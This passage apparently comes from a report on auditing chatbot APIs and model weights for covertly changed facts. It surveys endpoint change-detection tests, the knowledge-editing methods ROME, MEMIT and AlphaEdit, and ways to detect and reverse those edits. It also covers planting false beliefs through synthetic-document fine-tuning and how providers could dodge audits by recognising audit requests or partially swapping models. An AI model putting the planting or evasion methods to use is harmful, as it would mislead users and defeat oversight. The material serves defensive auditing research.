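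|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 and one pass through each method's prompts per hour. At that price, log probability tracking sends one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Its cost advantage is very large, but its accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because the two intervals overlap widely. The accuracy advantage was clear for some types of change, such as pruning. To detect pruning reliably, Gao and colleagues' test needed half of the weights to be removed, the algebra questions needed a sixteenth, and log probability tracking needed a thousandth or less.

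All three methods performed poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. After one step on the smallest model, LoRA had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Detection therefore seems to depend heavily on how much the weights change, and a change that greatly affects one answer may not move the weights much.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

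No provider confirmed any of the 37 detections. The researchers wrote to some providers about early detections. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the researchers cannot tell how many of the 37 detections were real changes or how many changes the monitoring missed.

The live rule was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It compared each day's responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens have changed by a factor of roughly 2.7 on average. The rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it would probably miss gradual drift because it compares only neighbouring days.

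### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Many endpoints return no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses only the output text. B3IT searches for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are about equally likely to come next. Using these prompts makes it nearly as sensitive as tests that use log probabilities.

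At low temperature, a small change in scores can greatly change the probabilities of two tied tokens. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01 relative to another's. The table shows how the first token's probability changes if the two were tied before the update, and if the first was already ahead by one point.

| Temperature | Tied before the update | Ahead by one point before the update |
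|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | over 99.99% → over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | practically 100% → practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → over 99.99% | practically 100% → practically 100% |

At temperature 1, an auditor would need more than 600,000 answers per period to detect the update with either prompt, assuming the usual 5% false positive rate and 80% power. At temperature 0.001, a handful of answers to the tied prompt are enough, but no realistic number of answers to the other prompt would reveal the update.

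Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $h$ be the direction in which an update moves the weights, $J_z$ the matrix of each weight's effect on each token's score, and $\Sigma(p)$ the covariance matrix of a single random draw from the token probabilities $p$. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on one signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h$$

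With only two candidate tokens, the ratio reduces to $p(1-p)\,g^2/T^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $g$ is how fast the update changes the gap between the two scores. If one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than $T^2$ does, so the signal disappears. If the tokens tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter while $T^2$ goes to zero, so the signal grows without limit. For any number of tokens, with $k$ of them sharing the highest score, the theorem states that as $T\to0$:

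$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)\to\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k=1\\ \infty & \text{if } k\ge 2 \text{ and } h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathcal M}J_z h\neq 0\end{cases}$$

$\Sigma_{\mathcal M}$ is the covariance matrix when the tied tokens are equally likely and all others have probability zero. The researchers call the abrupt switch between the two cases a phase transition. The condition in the second case requires the update to change the tied tokens' scores relative to each other. A random change to the weights does this with probability one.

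Exact ties should never happen if scores are real numbers. They happen in practice because computers round the scores, and because batching and other server noise push near-ties one way or the other. Border inputs are therefore usable partly because of the same noise that makes a temperature-zero audit unreliable.

An auditor can find border inputs without any knowledge of the model. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose replies don't all start with the same token. In the laboratory, 20,000 candidates yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. The auditor then picks five, records 50 replies to each as the baseline, and later requests three more replies to each. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely first tokens produces the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single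 prompt would not be reliable. The experiments therefore average the gap between old and new token frequencies over the five prompts.

On TinyChange versions of nine models, B3IT reached an area under the curve of 0.9 for $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

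Border inputs were also common in commercial systems, where 78% of 131 endpoints from 34 providers had at least one. But a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the auditor may have to search for new ones after a real change.

In the live test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days, and found eight changes. One matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that on January 29 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model a few days earlier, so the other two companies may have done something similar, but this is a guess based on Together AI's records.

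The confirmed case shows that B3IT can detect a real change without the provider's cooperation. But Together AI had announced this change, and it replaced the whole model with one that had twice as many weights. The case doesn't show that B3IT can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning on a live endpoint, where noise is harder to control than in a laboratory.

### Fixed prompts, ordinary prompts and random choices

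A third kind of monitoring doesn't require finding new prompts for each model. Stability Monitor, the tool by Leshin and colleagues that adds up e-values over repeated checks, sends the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. It converts each short reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text, and measures the energy distance between old and new vectors. This distance works much like the MMD, but is based on how far apart replies are instead of how similar they are. Because every endpoint receives the same prompts, the results also show which provider's version of a model differs from the others.

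The researchers tested five kinds of change on a model they hosted themselves. The tool detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. Only the small temperature change mentioned earlier took longer to detect. In live monitoring of Kimi-K2 in November 2025, the tool detected no change in the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, but raised an alarm at nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint. An endpoint like DeepInfra's is hard to audit for other changes, since the alarm from a deliberate update would not stand out.

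A dishonest provider might recognise repeated or strange prompts and answer them with the original model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to make this difficult. The auditor takes prompts from real conversations and sends each to the endpoint only once. The auditor also runs each prompt 100 times on a trusted copy of the model, where the provider can't see the repetition.

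The test then checks whether the endpoint's reply looks like a typical reply from the copy. For each token in the reply, the copy's probabilities give a rank, with 1 for the token the copy thinks likeliest, 2 for the next, and so on. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The auditor compares the endpoint's score $s_i$ for prompt $i$ with the copy's $m$ scores $s_{ij}$ for the same prompt:

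$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{s_{ij}=s_i\}\right)$$

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's replies, so the values of $r_i$ for many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near one end indicate a different model.

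Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that substitute another model in some share of requests, and averaged each test's statistical power over all shares from 0% to 100%. With 100 requests per audit, their test had an average power between 0.86 and 0.90 against hidden system prompts that remove a model's safety behaviour, and between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit quantization. Against 8-bit quantization of Gemma and Mistral models, its average power was 0.05, and the two other tests they tried did no better than 0.09. Stability Monitor detected 8-bit quantization, but it used 800 requests and a different model, so the results don't show which method is better.

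The rank-based test also requires the auditor to have a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with public weights. This excludes most of the chatbots that people get their facts from.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that removes this limit for one common case, the relay. A relay is a company that resells access to other companies' models, and its customers can't see which model answers. The auditor asks five questions, 50 times each, that call for a simple choice from a fixed list, such as a letter, number or colour. The auditor then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the developer's own endpoint. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and the choices they make most often differ from one model to another. The test needs no weights or log probabilities, so it works for closed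 models too.

For each question, a standard chi-squared test compares the frequencies and gives a p-value $p_j$. The method then combines the $J$ p-values with the formula

$$T_{\text{Cauchy}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right]$$

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to this sum, while a p-value of 0.001 adds about 318. If one of five questions gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, whereas a simple average would be about 0.4. The combined test can therefore detect a strong signal from a single question that averaging would miss. This could also help an auditor of facts, who expects most answers to stay the same.

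Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 current models, including swaps within the Claude and GPT families. The average p-value was well below 0.01 for every swap, and around 0.5 when the relay served the right model. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In simulations, the stored answers could often also be used to identify the substitute and estimate how many requests it had answered. But the test has to treat the developer's endpoint as the standard, so if the developer changes the model, a relay that faithfully passes on the change may fail the audit because the stored answers are out of date.

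### What an alarm means

A positive result from any of these tests means that the output statistics have changed by more than chance would explain, but it does not identify the cause. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about an endpoint run by Parasail, which then confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The model's weights may have been identical before and after the switch.

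Other causes can be even more trivial. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log probability study was probably superficial, because the token names changed but their probabilities did not. When Zhu and colleagues applied a test based on Gao and colleagues' method to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the test detected a difference in every trial. The only obvious cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

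Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should also disclose hardware changes, because any systematic change in output can affect the reproducibility of research. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment, but most such alarms will be false leads for someone concerned about common knowledge. They will also be regular, at about one suspected change per endpoint per year.

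The tests also don't show which fact to check, so the sensible response to a detected change is to rerun the full list of factual questions and compare the answers with the stored baseline. The auditor can use a cheap hourly test to decide when to run this more expensive check, but only if the test detects the kinds of change the auditor is worried about.

### Would these tests notice one changed fact?

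TinyChange covers fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, but not knowledge edits, which directly alter weights to change one fact and leave everything else alone. The main experiments with the other tests don't include such edits either. We can therefore only infer whether an edit that makes the model credit Doss would shift its reply to "x".

Some evidence suggests that a test can detect fine-tuning even when its prompts are unrelated to the training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and then tested it on Wikipedia snippets. Their test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. They conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text, and suggest that this may matter for model editing. Log probability tracking, using only the letter "x" as a prompt, could also detect a single training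 step on one unrelated conversation.

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, a knowledge edit is designed to protect unrelated prompts, so it may be harder to detect. Every method already had difficulty detecting LoRA, which makes smaller changes but does not try to protect those prompts. The B3IT theorem's guarantee covers almost every direction in which the weights could move, but someone who designs an edit does not choose the direction at random. An edit that barely changes the scores on unrelated prompts also barely changes the gap between two tied tokens, so the signal may be too weak to notice.

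More samples would help up to a point. An auditor would need about 1,000 responses, which is still cheap, to detect a shift in the log probabilities for "x" one-tenth the size of the smallest that ten responses can reveal. But the endpoint would have to stay otherwise constant while the auditor collects them, and a hardware switch could easily cause a larger shift than the edit. So on a live endpoint, a probe unrelated to the edited fact would probably miss a careful edit of one fact, though it might detect a careless one. Researchers could test this by editing single facts in an open model and running log probability tracking and B3IT before and after.

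We can tell without an experiment that sending "x" would miss some other causes of a changed answer. If a chatbot credits Doss because somebody has edited a web page that its search tool retrieves, the reply to "x" will stay the same, because "x" doesn't trigger a search for the bridge. The same applies if the provider's software sends only questions about bridges to a different model. The test might detect a new line in the system prompt, because the model reads that line before every message, including "x", so it could shift the probabilities slightly. But the hidden prompts that Zhu and colleagues detected were meant to change the model's behaviour everywhere, and a line about one bridge would presumably have a much weaker effect.

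An auditor can avoid the problem by using the factual questions themselves as probes, since log probability tracking does not require the prompt to be "x". The auditor could ask who designed the Kessel Bridge, request only the surname, and record the log probability of the first token. The drop in the earlier example, from −0.11 to −0.51, would be easy to see in a few responses if server noise were small.

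The cost would be low even for a long list. Testing 10,000 facts would take eleven responses per fact in each period, because with ten, the smallest p-value the permutation test can produce is about 0.00001, which is above the Bonferroni threshold. For questions of about 15 tokens, the 110,000 requests in each period would cost around $6 at the prices in the log probability study. A hardware switch would probably shift many of the results slightly, so the auditor should look for facts whose results shifted much more than the rest. Chauvin and colleagues did not try this approach, and it would work only for endpoints that return log probabilities and facts that fit into a short answer.

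### Missing probabilities, hidden reasoning and evasive providers

Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, but only 164 returned log probabilities. Log probability tracking cannot be used on the rest. Providers can also restrict log probabilities further at any time. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. This blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. Paying for 16 tokens would raise the yearly cost of tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70, so the restriction is more an inconvenience than an obstacle.

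Reasoning models are harder to test because they write out intermediate steps before the answer, and many small random choices in those steps can affect the first word the user sees. B3IT switches reasoning off where possible, or uses the first word of the reasoning if the endpoint returns it. On two of the 131 endpoints, both serving OpenAI's gpt-oss models through Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning was hidden and the method failed. The relay test also switches reasoning off or sets it as low as the provider permits. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a model answers when it reasons at length, which may be how many people use it.

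A provider could actively hide a change by recognising likely audit requests and answering them with the old model, or by replaying stored responses to common short prompts. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This may deter a large company, but the deterrence depends on the provider's incentives rather than on the test itself.

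A provider can also weaken the evidence by sending only a share $q$ of requests to a different model. The gap between the old and new answer probabilities then shrinks to $q$ times its full size, and the MMD, which depends on the square of the gap, shrinks to $q^2$ times. At a share of 10%, the MMD is one hundredth of what it would be for a complete swap. Ordinary-looking prompts make it harder for the provider to identify the auditor's requests and exempt them from the swap, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could serve the original model for the prompts most likely to reveal the swap.

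Even a valid result applies only to the requests the auditor sent. Miao and colleagues note that substitution rates can differ between audited requests and those of ordinary users, and no statistical test on the audited requests can correct for this. Trusted hardware that certifies which program produced each reply could in principle solve this problem, but it needs the provider's cooperation. Otherwise, auditors need samples from real users' accounts, including those on chatbot products, where search, stored memories and location can alter an answer even when the API endpoint has not changed.

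## Finding planted facts inside a model's weights

Some methods of planting a fact leave a recognisable trace in a model's weights. Researchers have used this trace to recover the new answer, and often the old one, without knowing which fact was changed, so an auditor who can read the weights may not need to guess which question to ask. The trace is much fainter for a newer editing method. A plausible falsehood learned from thousands of made-up documents can also look much like real knowledge inside the model.

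### How to edit one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a knowledge-editing method that detection research still uses as a standard test case. The paper describes a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation ("is located in") and an object (Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, such as changing Seattle to Paris. In the bridge example, an edit would keep "Kessel Bridge" and "designed by" and replace Marent with Doss.

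A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token separately. To find out where facts come from, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a second run, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. Restoring a state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward steps contributed most of this effect, and attention steps contributed little.

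ROME therefore treats one matrix $W$ in a middle feed-forward step as a lookup table. By the end of the subject's name, the model has turned the name into a list of numbers, the key $k$. Multiplying the key by the matrix gives another list, the value $v$, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To plant a fact, the editor computes the subject's key $k_*$, averaged over 50 short random contexts. The editor then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be. The last step replaces $W$ with

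$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys tend to occur together in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, it follows from the formula that the output moves by a fraction of the same correction:

$$\hat Wk-Wk=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

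The fraction is 1 for the Kessel Bridge. If it is 0.02 for another bridge, that bridge's value changes by 2% of the correction. The formula keeps such changes as small as possible over ordinary text, so an edit may barely affect the result of a probe like the letter "x". The added matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. It can change every number in $W$, but two lists of numbers describe it completely.

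Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. The edited model preferred the new answer in nearly every case and for 96% of rephrased questions. On questions about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it preferred the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements planted them just as reliably, but accuracy on similar subjects fell to 40%.

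A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An auditor could look for contradictions by asking questions in reverse, such as which bridges Marent designed. But a careful editor would make both edits, and unedited models also give contradictory answers.

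An edit's effect on unrelated text varies greatly. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on a sample from Wikipedia. Single ROME edits raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights. MEMIT, a later method, planted 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL at once and raised it only to 17.9. The tests for changed endpoints would very likely detect an increase as large as the first, but average increases as small as the other two leave them little to detect.

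### Checking a list of suspects

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a detector for an auditor who has a list of facts and wants to know which have been edited. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has six billion weights, using four methods and 1,000 facts from each of two datasets. They kept only the edits that also worked on a rephrased question.

For each fact, the detector uses the model's internal state at the last token of the question and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, then tested it on others. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the detector flagged). As a control, they ran the procedure on unedited models and got scores between 46% and 50%, about what guessing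 would give.

| Editing method | F1 with internal states and probabilities | F1 with probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 89–96% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 68–87% |
| MEND | 54–81% | 73–82% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% | 65–74% |

ROME and MEMIT calculate the weight change for a layer identified as storing facts. MEND and MALMEN use a second neural network to predict the change, and their edits were generally harder to detect.

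The right-hand column suggests that grey-box access could be nearly enough. But the detector uses 1,000 probabilities per question, far more than the 5 to 20 that some providers return. The researchers point out that an auditor could in theory estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers. Estimating them for the unlikely tokens near the bottom of the list would take a very large number of samples.

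The detector relies largely on edited models assigning unusually high probabilities to planted answers. In GPT-2 XL, Holmov and colleagues found that the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answers averaged 0.87 after a ROME edit. The contrast may be weaker for common knowledge, because models often already assign high probabilities to such facts. If a model gave Marent a probability of 0.90 before the edit, a probability of 0.95 for Doss afterwards would not be unusual.

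Even at its best, the detector would raise many false alarms on a long list of facts. For ROME edits to GPT-J on one dataset, its precision was 98.6% and its recall 97.4%. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, as the control scores suggest, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, it would raise about 140 false alarms on a list of 10,000 facts with one edit. An auditor could still check 140 answers against reference works in a day or two, so the detector would be useful for narrowing the list.

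An auditor can train a detector on known edits in a related model instead of the suspect model itself. The researchers trained the detector on an edited GPT-2 XL and applied it to a version further trained to follow instructions. For ROME edits on one dataset, the F1 score was 95%, compared with 96.6% on the original model. When the dataset also changed, scores for ROME were still 83% to 91%, but MALMEN detectors trained on one dataset scored only 7% and 26% on the other. In every case the researchers knew which editing method to train for, which a real auditor might not know.

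### Reading the new answer from the weights

A list of suspected facts doesn't help if the edited fact isn't on it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents EditScope, a method that recovers the new object from the edited matrix alone, so it can produce "Doss" without a question about bridges.

EditScope looks for the planted fact in the edited matrix instead of asking the model a question. The researchers put an edited matrix into the model and give the model the same five meaningless invented tokens each time. They then adjust other weights in a single layer until the model outputs the object that the edit planted. They repeat this with 600 matrices, each from a different known edit. Since the tokens are always the same, the model can produce the right object only by using information in the matrix. Afterwards, the auditor inserts a matrix with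 an unknown edit and reads the output.

EditScope's accuracy on new ROME edits ranged from 91% for Qwen 2.5 to 99% for GPT-2 XL. Its accuracy for Qwen fell to 89% on edits made with a slightly improved version of ROME. On kinds of relation absent from its training, its accuracy was between 85% and nearly 100%.

An auditor who recovers the object of an edited fact, such as "Doss", still has to find out that the edit concerns the Kessel Bridge. A common object such as "London" would narrow the search much less. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to identify the relation, though neither method recovers the subject. With 30 relations to choose from, the classifier was right for 65% of edits to GPT-2 XL but only 27% of edits to Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

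Using EditScope also requires knowing which matrix to examine. In the two older GPT models, ROME made the rows of the edited matrix point in noticeably more similar directions, which distinguished the edited layer from the others. The researchers found no such increase in Llama 3.

The most serious limit appeared with AlphaEdit, a 2025 editing method that changes the weights only in directions that have little effect on the knowledge it is meant to preserve. EditScope recovered 1.9% of AlphaEdit's edits in GPT-2 XL and 2.8% in Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit makes the new object less dominant than ROME does. EditScope recovered over 99% of MEND edits in both GPT models, but its results on MEMIT were less even, with 91% for Qwen and 66% for Mistral. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore rule out edits made with some methods, but not with others such as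 AlphaEdit.

### Bringing back the old answer

The dominance of the new object can also be used to undo an edit. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition sorts from largest to smallest:

$$W'=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$$

Here $W'$ is the edited matrix, each $\sigma_i$ is the size of a piece, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are lists of numbers that give its direction. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, so if it is large enough, it should appear among the first few pieces. Removing those pieces should remove the edit while leaving most of the original matrix in place.

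In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Youssef and colleagues tested 310 edits, removing up to 15 pieces. The table shows the highest share of old answers they recovered for each model, and how often the edited answer remained at that setting.

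| Model | Weights | Old answer restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The researchers could choose the best number of pieces to remove because they knew the original answers. An auditor would not know them, but removing 15 pieces from every model gives nearly the same results. The repair did not worsen Llama 3's performance on six standard language tasks.

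"Restored" means only that the next token matched the original model's. Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". After an edit changed the answer to "soccer" and the repair was applied, the continuation was "for the New York Jets". This counts as restored because the first token matches, even though the team is different. The method is therefore better at showing that an answer has been tampered with than at recovering the exact original answer.

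MEMIT edits were harder to reverse when there were more of them. With 1,000 facts edited at once, the best recovery was 59% for GPT-J, 67% for Mistral and 47% for Qwen, and it required removing between 105 and 1,065 pieces from each edited matrix. Results were similar when the edits came in ten successive batches of 100. AlphaEdit edits were reversible too, even though EditScope could not read them. Recovery was about 81% for GPT-2 XL and 62% to 64% for Llama 3, whether the researchers had made one edit or 1,000. But this required removing hundreds or thousands of pieces, and an auditor would have no obvious way to know when to stop.

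Holmov and colleagues asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights in an edited matrix and sets the others to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the model prefer the old answer, removed few weights, and kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model. They used a single mask for 3,000 ROME edits, so it could not work by fitting only one of them.

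The mask then worked on 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. For ROME, it made the model prefer the old answer in 82% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for Llama 3.2 and 68% for Qwen 2.5. Masks for MEMIT did so in 70% to 78% of cases. They removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer. Leaving the mask in place reduced the success rate of new ROME edits from 98% to 38%.

These results suggest that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the signal in the edited layer about 35 times as large as normal. Attention steps in later layers then gave this signal too much weight, while the later feed-forward steps changed little. Applying the mask removed the excess attention, and the old answer came back. Holmov and colleagues argue that this explains why edited models often fail to adjust related facts. A model edited to credit Doss may still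 describe the Kessel Bridge as an example of Marent's style, and an auditor could discover this inconsistency with ordinary questions.

An auditor could also question a model about a list of facts before and after these repairs, then investigate the answers that change. Youssef and colleagues tried something similar with unrelated Wikipedia text, removing from 0 to 15 pieces and counting the different continuations for each snippet. With GPT-J, the average was 2.46 continuations for edited weights and 1.37 for unedited ones. With Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.84 versus 1.36. Removing pieces changes some of the output even in an unedited model, so a long list of facts would produce many false leads.

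### Planting facts with documents

Someone with more time and computing power can plant a fact through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on documents that take the fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible. Its procedure builds on work by Wang and colleagues from earlier that year.

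The method starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false fact is true. One such false fact is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A language model then generates document types, ideas for individual documents, and finally the documents themselves, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. After another round of criticism and revision, the researchers trained Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

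Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model believes a planted fact. They count a belief as deep if it affects the model's answers to related questions, survives challenges, and resembles true statements in the model's internal states. They planted 24 facts in four groups, from recent events the model could not know about to obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

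Training on planted documents changed far more than the models' answers to direct questions about the fact. When asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, the models used the false temperature. System prompts had the same effect, but it often disappeared when another model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation. Models trained on documents usually held their position and cited details from the invented world. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often planting one aspect of a story without the rest.

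More reasoning did not help either. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically before answering. The length of its reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, had almost no relationship to how often it gave the false answer. In one case its reasoning included 350°F and described this as common advice, but the model still chose the false answer, 450°F. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking a model to check itself.

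Obvious falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. This instability gives some protection to the best-established common knowledge, such as basic science. It does not protect facts such as who designed a bridge, because crediting Doss contradicts specific sources but nothing else the model has learned about the world.

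Slocum and colleagues looked for planted facts inside the models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones along a direction in a model's internal states. They first trained probes on general knowledge questions and applied them to the planted facts. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes mostly labelled the planted statement true and the correct statement false, so a truth probe of this kind would mislead an auditor.

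They then tried a more demanding test on a smaller Llama model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the topics, then had it classify the remaining one. It identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The Kessel Bridge would probably belong with the plausible earlier events.

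This test gave the probe a great advantage, since it was trained with the correct true and false labels for the other 59 topics, including the planted ones. Its successes also may not show that the model distinguished truth from falsehood. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe partly responded to this difference. They included planted true facts to reduce the problem, but someone who wrote documents with fewer such words might leave a weaker trace.

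A planted belief can also depend on the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on synthetic documents about a fact while its system prompt states that fact. This produced stronger beliefs than an ordinary prompt did, but the model abandoned them more easily when repeatedly challenged than it did beliefs instilled by training on 10,000 documents about a single fact. If a provider used this approach, an auditor with the weights might find that the model readily accepts what its prompt says, but would need the prompt to see what users are being told.

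### What an earlier version adds

A ROME edit is easy to find if the auditor has an earlier copy of the model. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives zero everywhere except in one matrix, where the difference has rank one. The formula also implies that the rows of this difference are multiples of $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}$, so multiplying one of them by $C$ gives the key of the edited subject, up to a scale factor. The auditor can then compute the keys of many names and find the best match. This could identify the Kessel Bridge, the part of the fact that EditScope does not identify.

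Anyone who downloads an altered copy of a Llama model can compare it with Meta's original in this way. The comparison becomes much harder if whoever made the edit then trained the whole model further, because every matrix would differ and the edit would be only a small part of the difference. Facts planted by training on documents are also harder to find this way. Slocum and colleagues changed the weights through LoRA, the small trainable add-on described earlier, which also produces a low-rank difference from the original. But that difference comes from training on tens of thousands of documents, so it does not identify a single subject's key.

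The auditor can instead run both versions on the same text and compare their internal states, known as activations. If the new version represents ordinary sentences as though they were related to baking, that suggests its training involved baking. Such clues may be much stronger in laboratory models than in commercial ones, because laboratory training tends to be narrow. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages and marked the synthetic documents with a tag, because the model otherwise brought up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Even with these steps, half of the training documents concerned one fact. A developer who scattered the same documents through a large and varied training set would probably leave a weaker trace in the model's activations on unrelated text.

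### From test models to commercial chatbots

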